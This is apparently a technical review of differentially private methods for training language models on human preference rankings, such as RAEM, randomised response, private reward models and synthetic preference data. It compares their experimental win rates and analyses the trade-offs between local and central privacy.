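A group of three would include the favourite 62% of the time and reveal 0.1226 nats under rank-level privacy, almost the maximum of 0.1233 for any release. RAEM reveals much less because it has to hide the positions of all eight answers, any of which can affect which group it sends. For learning rewards, however, a group chosen by subset selection is also only about 0.3 times as useful as a private comparison, because most of what it reveals is the rater's random variation.

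## What the training experiments show

By the earlier calculation, RAEM's labels should carry about twice as much information about rewards as randomised-response labels at an item-level budget of 1. Chen and colleagues trained language models on both kinds of label. The models trained on RAEM's labels had the higher average score in all six main comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points.

The training experiments used ListUltraFeedback, a dataset that Zhao and colleagues built to test PPA, with 59,880 training lists of eight answers each. The rankings came from the scores of the dataset's reward model, ArmoRM, instead of from human raters. A simulated device turned each ranking into noisy top-four labels, and the models trained on those labels with KTO for one pass through the data.

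The starting versions of Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B had already been trained for conversation on about 208,000 example dialogues. Judges compared each trained model's answers with those of its starting version, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. Two reward models, ArmoRM itself and one that compares answers in pairs, judged answers to 1,968 held-out prompts. GPT-4 Turbo judged answers on two public benchmarks, AlpacaEval (805 prompts) and MT-Bench (80 prompts). The table gives the average of the four win rates in percent.

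| Item-level budget | Qwen2-0.5B, randomised response | Qwen2-0.5B, RAEM | Mistral-7B, randomised response | Mistral-7B, RAEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48.0 | 51.2 | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| 1 | 51.1 | 52.9 | 84.7 | 85.3 |
| 3 | 57.1 | 59.6 | 85.8 | 86.7 |

With clean labels, KTO reached 60.8 on Qwen and 87.1 on Mistral. At a privacy budget of 1, Qwen achieved about a quarter of its clean-label improvement over the starting model with RAEM and about a tenth with randomised response. At a budget of 3, it achieved about nine tenths with RAEM and about two thirds with randomised response.

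The noise did surprisingly little harm to Mistral. At a budget of 0.5, randomised response flips 43.8% of the labels, yet the trained model won 84% of the time. The amount of data partly explains this. By Wu and colleagues' formula, the 479,040 noisy labels are worth about 7,400 clean ones, which may be enough for a capable model. The labels may also have been easy to learn. Each prompt had nine candidate answers, four from an older collection and five from a single fine-tuned Llama model. If ArmoRM usually preferred the Llama answers, the labels mostly recorded which source an answer came from, and a model can learn that from very noisy data. Chen and colleagues report no run with completely random labels, which would show how much of Mistral's improvement depended on the labels.

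### How far the judges agree

RAEM beat randomised response in 20 of the 24 individual win-rate comparisons. Three of the four exceptions were on MT-Bench, where randomised response won for Qwen at the two smaller budgets. The table shows Qwen's results at those budgets and two runs on clean data.

| Qwen2-0.5B training | Pairwise reward model | ArmoRM | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
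| PPA, clean rankings | 66.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 56.4 |
| KTO, clean labels | 67.8 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 60.1 |
| Randomised response, budget 0.5 | 52.9 | 38.6 | 48.0 | 52.5 |
| RAEM, budget 0.5 | 59.2 | 43.6 | 51.8 | 50.1 |
| Randomised response, budget 1 | 57.9 | 43.7 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| RAEM, budget 1 | 61.2 | 49.1 | 50.6 | 50.6 |

MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5.6 points, which is too large to reliably detect differences of one or two points. Yet MT-Bench counts for a quarter of the average. Without it, RAEM's lead on Qwen grows as the privacy budget shrinks, from 2.1 points at a budget of 3 to 2.9 at 1 and 5.0 at 0.5.

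The ArmoRM results are more worrying because ArmoRM produced the rankings, yet at budgets of 0.5 and 1 it rated the starting model's answers above those of the privately trained Qwen, even with RAEM. The pairwise judge scored the same trained models as clearly improved, so whether private training helped Qwen at these budgets depends on the judge.

Chen and colleagues repeated the Mistral runs at a budget of 1 with two more random seeds. Over the three seeds, RAEM averaged 85.4 and randomised response 84.6, and RAEM did better on all four measures with every seed, so its lead there is unlikely to be due to luck in training. They did not repeat the Qwen runs, where the differences between methods are larger but the judges disagree more.

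### Why the order within each half helps

Two further experiments on Qwen tested which part of RAEM matters. One kept randomised response but then changed labels at random until exactly four were good. The other used the equal-weight version of RAEM, which still draws a whole group of four but ignores the order within each half. The average win rates were as follows.

| Labels for Qwen2-0.5B | Budget of 0.5 | Budget of 1 |
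|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 48.0 | 51.1 |
| Randomised response, adjusted to four good labels | 47.5 | 50.3 |
| Group of four, equal weights within each half | 47.8 | 50.9 |
| RAEM | 51.1 | 52.9 |

(RAEM's first figure is 51.1 here and 51.2 in the main results because the two tables in the paper give slightly different MT-Bench scores.)

The whole gain came from using the order within each half. Fixing the number of good labels didn't help, and neither did drawing them together. Having fewer wrong labels can't explain the gain, because RAEM's average flip rate at a budget of 1 is slightly higher than that of the equal-weight version (36.3% compared with 36.0%).

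The KTO loss explains why the position of the errors matters. Let $\ell$ be the loss for an answer with its true label. Chen and colleagues set both of KTO's weights, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, to 1. Because $\sigma(a)+\sigma(-a)=1$, the loss for the opposite label is then exactly $1-\ell$. If the label flips with probability $\rho$, the expected loss is

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell+\rho\,(1-\ell)=(1-2\rho)\,\ell+\rho.$$

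On average, flipping labels therefore multiplies each answer's effect on the model by $1-2\rho$ without changing its direction. With randomised response at a budget of 1, the multiplier is 0.24 for all eight answers. With RAEM, it is 0.46 for the first and last, 0.35 for the second and seventh, 0.21 for the third and sixth, and 0.07 for the middle two. Under RAEM's noise, a model trained with KTO in effect learns mostly from the best and worst answers.

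RAEM might also lead because learning mostly from the extremes is a better way to train, even without privacy. A KTO run on clean labels with the same weights would test this, but Chen and colleagues did not include one.

The experiments also included DPO training on RAEM's labels, with answers labelled good paired with answers labelled bad, which is post-processing. With DPO, Qwen averaged 52.3 at a privacy budget of 1, close to its 52.9 with KTO. At a budget of 3, it averaged 56.1 with DPO, well below its 59.6 with KTO. At that budget, DPO with RAEM also did worse than KTO with randomised response, so the training method mattered more than the privacy mechanism. DPO's loss lacks the symmetry that protects KTO from biased training on flipped labels. But DPO fell further behind when there was less noise, so bias alone doesn't explain the gap.

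### Longer lists at a fixed budget

In one experiment, again with Qwen and a budget of 1, Chen and colleagues ran RAEM on random subsets of the eight answers. Larger subsets gave better models, which they attribute to the greater chance of including both a very good and a very bad answer.

They then kept the true best and worst answers in every subset and filled the other places at random. With this method, adding more answers did not always help, because the extra ones tended to fall near the middle of the ranking and had unreliable labels. A real device couldn't select answers this way without using some privacy budget, since the selection reveals the top and bottom of the ranking.

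The result for random subsets is the best evidence in the paper that longer lists remain useful after privatisation. But protection of the whole ranking weakens as the list grows. If half the answers get good labels, RAEM at an item-level budget of 1 has a rank-level privacy loss of 2 with four answers and 4 with eight. Longer subsets also give the model more text and labels to train on. The experiment therefore supports longer lists for raters who want only item-level privacy, but it does not show what would happen if every subset had the same rank-level budget.

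### Whether there was a listwise benefit to lose

The experiments don't directly test Chen and colleagues' claim that noise cancels the benefit of listwise training, because no run used a privatised full ranking.

The clean runs also suggest that noise had little benefit to cancel. PPA averaged 61.4 on Qwen and 87.2 on Mistral, only 0.6 and 0.1 points more than KTO with plain top-four labels. SLiC matched KTO on Qwen and trailed it by 0.1 on Mistral. PPA's small lead on Qwen depends on the judge, since it beat KTO by 5.4 points according to ArmoRM but trailed it by 3.7 on MT-Bench.

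The benefit looks much larger when compared with training on a single pair. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on the same clean data, training on only the best and worst answers gave an average of 57.1 on Qwen and 67.4 on Mistral, while PPA gave 60.2 and 80.9. Top-four labels may therefore capture most of what a list adds to a pair, at least in this dataset. Chen and colleagues did not train any models on single pairs, clean or private.

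Order within each half seems to be more useful when the data is noisy. On clean data, PPA gained 0.6 points on Qwen by using the full order instead of top-four labels. Under privacy, RAEM used the same order to gain 2.0 points over the equal-weight version at a budget of 1 and 3.3 points at 0.5. Clean top-four labels are correct regardless of each answer's exact position, but when a mechanism has to introduce errors, the positions can be used to control where those errors fall.

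All of these results come from rankings by one reward model, which applies the same standards to every prompt. People disagree with one another and contradict themselves, and privacy noise would add to that variation. With human rankings, RAEM's lead over randomised response could shrink or grow, and the near-tie between PPA and KTO might not hold.

### Private comparisons with help from the model

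Experiments on private pairs exist, but they use different data. *PROPS* (Teku, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a partly trained model to help label the data. It randomises every comparison and splits the data in half. A model trains with DPO on the noisy labels of one half, then predicts which answer people preferred in each pair of the other half. The method combines each prediction with that pair's noisy label and continues training on the combined labels. The model never receives a true label, so its predictions are post-processing of noisy labels.

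With two votes on each pair, the best rule is to accept the votes when they agree and follow the source with the lower error rate when they disagree. The trainer knows the flip rate $\rho$ of randomised response and can estimate the model's error rate as $(\mu-\rho)/(1-2\rho)$, where $\mu$ is the share of pairs on which the votes disagree.

GPT-4 compared the resulting models with models trained on the randomised labels alone, using about 100 prompts per test. The table shows how often PROPS won or tied, in percent. Truthy-DPO is a dataset of about a thousand comparisons.

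| Budget per comparison | AlpacaEval, Pythia-1B | AlpacaEval, GPT-2 Large | AlpacaEval, GPT-2 Medium | Truthy-DPO, Pythia-1B | Truthy-DPO, GPT-2 Large | Truthy-DPO, GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.2 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 66.4 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
| 0.5 | 64.8 | 75.6 | 86.2 | 56.0 | 71.2 | 60.8 |
| 1 | 59.4 | 70.8 | 84.4 | 63.4 | 52.4 | 46.4 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 37.6 | 75.4 | 62.2 | 58.0 | 54.8 |

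Most of these figures favour PROPS, but they count ties as wins, which inflates its scores. If one comparison in ten is a tie, two equally good methods would each score 55%. Against that baseline, 7 of the 24 results show no advantage for PROPS.

The larger wins may not come from better labels. In a check of the error estimate, Teku and colleagues put the first model's error rate at 41.5% for a budget of 1 and 46.8% for 0.5. Randomised response has lower error rates at those budgets, 26.9% and 37.8%, so PROPS would keep the original noisy labels under its rule. The model was more accurate than the labels only at a budget of 0.1. If the error rates were similar in the main comparison, PROPS trained on the same labels as its rival at budgets of 0.5 and 1, and its lead must have come from something else, such as training in two rounds.

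Teku and colleagues also compared PROPS with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which adds noise to each training update. At privacy budgets up to 1, PROPS won or tied between 50.6% and 81.0% of the time. DP-SGD had a harder task because it also hid the prompts and answers.

Chen and colleagues left PROPS out of their tests because it protects single comparisons and adds training stages. Its approach could still work for ranked lists, since a model trained on one private comparison per prompt could rank the remaining answers itself, with no further loss of privacy for the rater.

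### Noisy labels from a values survey

In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) trained models to predict how a group of people answered survey questions. They took 94 questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as religion and gender equality, and had a language model reword each one 20 times, which gave 1,500 training examples and 380 test examples. The label for each question was the group's median answer.

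The training experiments compared three ways to add privacy noise and measured the average error as a share of the answer scale. These are the best results for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Method | Lowest error | Budget at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.0917 | none |
| Randomised response | 0.0891 | 16 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.1289 | 32 |
| DP-SGD | 0.1453 | 513 |

The budgets in the table are too large to show much about useful privacy. At a budget of 16, with four possible answers per question, randomised response has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of changing even one of the 1,500 labels. Its best run had practically no noise and probably beat the clean baseline by luck. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that using single runs could have affected such comparisons.

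In a second test, which included smaller privacy budgets, models learned to match the distribution of answers in different countries. The untrained model scored 0.686 for similarity, and the model trained without privacy scored 0.843. At a budget of 1, randomised response scored 0.748 and the exponential mechanism 0.729, which are about two fifths and just over a quarter of the improvement achieved without privacy.

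Randomised response beat the exponential mechanism in Qi and colleagues' experiments, the reverse of Chen and colleagues' result. The two studies' exponential mechanisms score labels differently, which can explain the reversal. Qi and colleagues score each possible label by the share of respondents who chose it. As the privacy budget grows, their mechanism converges on the most common answer, which was a worse training label than the median even without noise. The score also does not account for how close two answers are on the scale. Chen and colleagues' equal-weight version similarly did not account for order, and it also had no advantage over randomised response.

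The stated budgets in the survey study also overstate the protection. Qi and colleagues randomise each reworded example separately, but all 20 versions of a question share one true label, so by composition a budget of 1 per example becomes 20 for the label. With four possible answers, someone who takes the most frequent of the 20 noisy labels would find the true one about nine times in ten.

### Why the scores don't compare

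The three studies use the same symbol ε for different promises and measure success in different ways.

| Study | What the budget covers | Preference training data | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Moving one answer in a list of eight | 59,880 lists | Win rate against the starting model |
| Teku and colleagues | One comparison | About 750 to 2,000 comparisons | Wins and ties against another private model |
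| Qi and colleagues, survey test | The label of one training example | 1,500 reworded questions | Error in predicting the label |

The 85% win rate for Mistral and the 84.4% win-or-tie rate for GPT-2 Medium are not directly comparable, although both come from a privacy budget of 1. For a single comparison, that budget is also the rank-level budget, while RAEM's rank-level loss is 4.

Even the same measure can give different results in different papers. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 80.9 for PPA on Mistral, while Chen and colleagues report 87.2 for the same method, dataset and benchmarks. The 6.3-point difference is about twice the largest gap between RAEM and randomised response in the main results, so only comparisons within one paper are informative.

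### The missing experiment

To test whether noise cancels the benefit of a list, researchers would have to train the same model on a private pair, a private full ranking and private top-four labels, each with the same rank-level budget. The table gives suitable settings for lists of eight.

| Release | Rank-level budget of 1 | Rank-level budget of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One random pair, by randomised response | Report true 73.1% of the time | Report true 98.2% of the time |
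| Full ranking, by the Mallows mechanism | Dispersion 1/28, 52.1% of pairs right | Dispersion 1/7, 58.2% of pairs right |
| Top-four labels, by RAEM | Item-level budget of 1/4, favourite labelled good 56.2% of the time | Item-level budget of 1, favourite labelled good 73.1% of the time |

The full rankings would go to a method that uses the order, such as PPA. The labels would go to KTO, and the pairs would go to DPO with a correction for the known flip rate. Chen and colleagues have already run RAEM at an item-level budget of 1, and those runs match the last column. A fair baseline for those runs is a single comparison with almost no noise.

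The pair does better in the information calculations at both budgets, but these cover only the information that the labels give about a ranking. Training on eight answers instead of two also gives the model four times as much text, which could matter more than the labels. Qwen's published average was higher with one clean best-and-worst pair in Zhao and colleagues' tests (57.1) than with RAEM at an item-level budget of 1 (52.9), but Mistral's was lower with the pair (67.4) than with RAEM (85.3). These figures come from different papers, and choosing the best and worst answers uses the ranking, so they show only that the outcome is hard to predict.

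To separate the two effects, the experiment should use pairs from the same prompts in one run and, to match the amount of text, pairs from four times as many prompts in another. It also needs a clean version of each method, a run with random labels, and several runs with new draws of the privacy noise. Rankings from many different people would make the best test data, because they would test private training on human disagreement as well as the noise.

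## How much of the noise comes from keeping privacy local

A trusted collector can protect full rankings with much less noise than raters' own devices would have to add. This holds if the collector releases only results computed from many people's rankings, because no one person can change those results much.

Suppose a collector wants to know what share of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The true share is 80% and the privacy budget is 1. In the central model, changing one of the $n$ votes changes the share by $1/n$, so Laplace noise with a scale of $1/n$ is enough. In the local model, each device uses randomised response and the collector corrects for the flips. The table gives the standard deviation of each kind of error in percentage points. Sampling error would occur even without privacy.

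| Raters | Sampling error | Central privacy noise | Local privacy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 9.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.014 | 0.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.040 | 0.00014 | 0.096 |

With a hundred times as many raters, the central noise is a hundred times smaller, but the local noise is only ten times smaller. The central noise soon becomes negligible, while the local noise stays 2.4 times as large as the sampling error however many raters take part.

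The same holds for full rankings. In the earlier example with Laplace noise on the positions of eight answers, rank-level privacy required about 2,050 people to reduce the noise in an average position to one place. A trusted collector who adds noise to the averages needs 46. Reducing the noise to a tenth of a place takes about 205,000 people without a trusted collector and 453 with one.

With only one rater, the local and central models of privacy need the same noise. A trusted collector who published a separate noisy ranking for each rater would therefore need just as much noise as local privacy does. In language-model training, where one or two people rank the answers to each prompt, any reduction in noise has to come from releasing something that pools many prompts, such as a reward model.

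### Learning rewards from comparisons

Chowdhury and colleagues prove the same pattern for rewards learned from pairs. Leaving out constants and the number of features, privacy adds an error of order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon n}\ \text{(central)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\sqrt n}\ \text{(local)}.$$

At a budget of 1 with 10,000 comparisons, these are 0.0001 and 0.0058, on a scale where the error without privacy is 0.01.

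Their central method adds a random linear term to the loss, then fits the Bradley-Terry model to the true labels. The trainer draws this term once, instead of randomising 10,000 labels. The guarantee is slightly weaker than pure differential privacy because it adds a small constant δ, loosely the chance that the usual limit fails, to the right side of the inequality.

The factors left out above matter for small datasets. With five features and a δ of 0.001, as in one of the simulations, the central privacy term is about 18 times larger. It falls below the ordinary error after about 320 comparisons, and at 10,000 it adds about 18% to that error instead of 1%. In the simulations, which used 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, the central method had less error than the local method but more than training without privacy.

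### Combining full rankings

Research on group rankings makes it possible to compare central and local errors for whole lists, because its privacy guarantees hide any change to one person's ranking. The table shows the central errors beside the local ones given earlier, again without constants, and both columns use pure differential privacy.

| Method | Approximation ratio | Central additive error | Local additive error |
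|---|---|---|---|
| Alabi and colleagues, all pairs | 1 + ξ | m⁴/(εn) | m³/(ε√n) |
| Alabi and colleagues, sorting | 5 + ξ | m³ log m/(εn) | m^2.5 log m/(ε√n) |
| Hillebrand and colleagues | 2 | m³/(εn), times logarithmic factors | m^2.5/(ε√n), times logarithmic factors |

In the last row, the local error is about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times the central error, which is 25 times for 5,000 people and eight answers. Halving the error takes twice as many people in the central model and four times as many in the local model.

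Even with a trusted collector, longer lists require more people. By the bounds in the last row, doubling the length of the list takes about twice as many people in either model to keep the same share of mistakes. Alabi and colleagues also prove that a central method with pure differential privacy needs at least about $m/\varepsilon$ people before it can reliably beat an arbitrary ranking. Their proof encodes yes-or-no answers in rankings, with the answer to each question determining whether two items at opposite ends of the list swap places. A good group ranking would reveal the majority's answer to every question, so known limits on answering many questions privately apply to rankings too.

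Allowing a small δ lowers the central error of the last method to about $m^{2.5}/(\varepsilon n)$. For short lists, a trusted collector can use the exponential mechanism on whole rankings, which reaches a ratio of 1 with an additive error of order $m^3\log m/(\varepsilon n)$. This mechanism has to score every possible ranking, which is easy for eight items (40,320 rankings) but infeasible for 30.

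### Privatising only the reward model

In RLHF, only the reward model needs the preference data, so its training is a natural place to add central noise. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, train the reward model privately and don't change the language model. A public model generates several answers to each prompt, and the private reward model selects one. Everything after the reward model's training is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. The guarantee covers the whole preference record, including the prompt and both answers.

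The trainer uses DP-SGD, which shortens any gradient above a set length before adding noise. Frequent shortening biases the training. In DPO, the gradient can be arbitrarily large when the model gives an answer a tiny probability. Cho and Sun avoid this by freezing a pretrained model and training one linear layer on top of it. The gradient for a comparison is then the difference between the two answers' features, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. If no feature vector is longer than $L$, no gradient is longer than $2L$.

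They prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most the order of

$$\frac{d}{n}+\frac{d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}$$

for a fixed penalty on leaving the starting model. This shortfall behaves like a squared error, so the $n^2$ here matches the $n$ in Chowdhury and colleagues' central rate. The privacy term is the smaller of the two once $n$ exceeds $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is only 100 comparisons at a budget of 0.1, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

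In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, a privacy budget of 1 and a strong penalty, their policy's shortfall was 43% of the starting policy's. Privatising both the reward model and the policy gave 106%, and private DPO gave 480%, so both methods left the policy worse than before training. But with a weak penalty and 100 comparisons, private DPO had about half the shortfall of their method.

They also trained on 32,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dialogues, using Gemma-2B. The private reward model ordered 58.9% of test pairs correctly at a budget of 0.5 and 59.7% at 2, while the two rival methods ordered between 51.9% and 53.0% correctly. The methods were not scored in quite the same way, because the rival methods produce a trained policy instead of a reward score. For them, the test scored each answer by its total log-probability under that policy, which also depends on the answer's length.

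Jiang and colleagues' local experiment on Anthropic dialogues, which used randomised response at a privacy budget of 1, reached 60.3% accuracy. Central training doesn't look better in this comparison, but it protected the text as well as the label, which is harder. The models also differed, and Cho and Sun suggest that their frozen features limited accuracy more than the noise did.

### Releasing synthetic preferences

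DPPrefSyn, the method in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, releases artificial comparisons instead of a reward model. A trusted party first turns each real comparison into the difference between two text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The party privately compresses these differences to 20 dimensions, groups them into five clusters meant to capture different kinds of preference, and trains a private linear reward model for each cluster.

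To make a synthetic comparison, a language model writes five answers to a public prompt. The program picks a cluster with probability proportional to its size, and that cluster's reward model scores the answers. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become the preferred and rejected answers, unless their scores are too close. Developers can train any number of models on the resulting data without using more of the privacy budget.

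With a privacy budget of 2, Pythia-2.8B trained on DPPrefSyn's synthetic comparisons won 56.5% of the time against the preferred answers in Anthropic's test data, as judged by GPT-4o. Private training on the real comparisons gave 37.0%, but training on them without privacy gave only 38.7%, so privacy noise can't explain most of the difference. The synthetic answers came from a stronger model, and training only to imitate the preferred ones gave 55.2%. DPPrefSyn reportedly still wins when the rival method uses the same prompts or the same answer generator.

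However, the model that generates the synthetic answers can determine whether synthetic data does better than private training on the real data. For Qwen-3-4B on another dataset, at a budget of 4, synthetic data gave a win rate of 86.5% with answers from a Qwen model and 51.7% with answers from a Llama model, compared with 54.9% for private training on the real data.

The synthetic data resists membership inference even without privacy noise, because the fine-tuned model never saw the real text. On Qwen-3-4B, the attack scored 0.51 against DPPrefSyn, compared with 0.5 for guessing, both at a privacy budget of 4 and with no noise. The formal guarantee still matters against attacks that nobody has tried.

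### Protecting everything one person contributes

The local model performs worst under user-level privacy. If a person makes 50 comparisons under a total budget of 3, randomised response has a budget of 0.06 for each and reports the true answer 51.5% of the time. By Wu and colleagues' formula, all 50 reports together are worth 0.045 of a clean comparison, while a single report with the full budget would be worth 0.82.

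*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* proposes a central method, AUP-RLHF, that benefits when each person contributes more comparisons. At each step, the trainer averages the gradients from each person's comparisons. These averages vary less between people as each person contributes more. The trainer runs a private test to check that most of the averages lie close together, then drops outliers and adds noise in proportion to the remaining spread. If $n$ people make $N$ comparisons each, the privacy part of the error bound shrinks as $1/(n\sqrt N)$. With randomised response, the error instead grows with $N$, as $\sqrt{N/n}$.

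More comparisons per person help only if the number of people stays the same. When the total number of comparisons was fixed, going from 5 per person to 50 raised AUP-RLHF's noise from 0.37 to 2.43 at a privacy budget of 1. The noise of a simpler method, which shortens each person's average gradient to a fixed length, rose from 1.10 to 2.40, so AUP-RLHF was less noisy at 5 comparisons per person but not at 50.

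The results also show that this guarantee is demanding even with a trusted trainer. In a summarisation test, 1,800 users contributed 50 comparisons each. After training with AUP-RLHF at a privacy budget of 8, Gemma-2-2B beat its starting version 63% of the time. At a budget of 3 it won only 39% of the time, so private training had made the model worse.

An appendix extends the theory to rankings of $K$ answers by replacing the pairwise loss with the Plackett-Luce loss. The error bound grows by a factor of $K^2$, or 64 for eight answers. That factor multiplies the ordinary error as well as the privacy error, so it doesn't measure how much error privacy adds. Zhu and colleagues' bound for full rankings without privacy has the same factor, and they consider that bound loose. The experiments used only pairs.

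### What a trusted trainer could do with a ranking

Cho and Sun's experiments and those for DPPrefSyn also used only pairs, but a full ranking need not require more noise in central training. Suppose the trainer averages the loss over all 28 pairs in a list of eight, as InstructGPT's developers did, and treats the list as one record. With the frozen features described above, each pair's gradient has length at most $2L$, so their average does too. Replacing the entire ranking therefore cannot change the update more than replacing one comparison could in pairwise training, and the same noise gives rank-level privacy.

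When the answers have nearly equal rewards, averaging over all the pairs makes a clean ranking of eight answers worth about nine separate comparisons. Under central privacy, the ranking keeps almost all of this advantage if enough people take part, because the privacy error becomes small beside the ordinary error. With few people or a very small budget, the central noise dominates and the ranking gains little. Under rank-level LDP at a budget of 1, a ranking of eight is worth at most 1.9 private comparisons, however many people take part. Nobody has yet tested this with a trained language model.

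### What raters give up

Central protection requires someone to hold the raw judgements, and adding noise during training does not protect the stored file. An employee can leak it, the company can use it to profile raters, and a court can order its disclosure. A rater who ranked eight answers on assisted dying has to trust the collector for as long as it keeps her ranking. Under LDP, a thief or a court gets only the noisy output that her device sent.

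Chen and colleagues describe two threats, an untrustworthy trainer and an attacker who studies the finished model. The three central designs protect only against the attacker, while local noise also limits what the trainer can learn.

| Design | Who sees the raw judgements | What the guarantee covers | Feedback tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model | The trainer | One comparison, with its text | Pairs |
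| DPPrefSyn | Whoever makes the synthetic data | One comparison, with its text | Pairs |
| AUP-RLHF | The trainer | All of one person's labels | Pairs |
| RAEM | Only the rater's device | One answer's move within one list | Ranked lists, released as noisy top-four labels |

A separate organisation, such as a university, could take over the trusted role. It could collect the rankings and give a developer only synthetic comparisons or a private reward model. The developer would never see a raw ranking, but raters would still have to trust the university.
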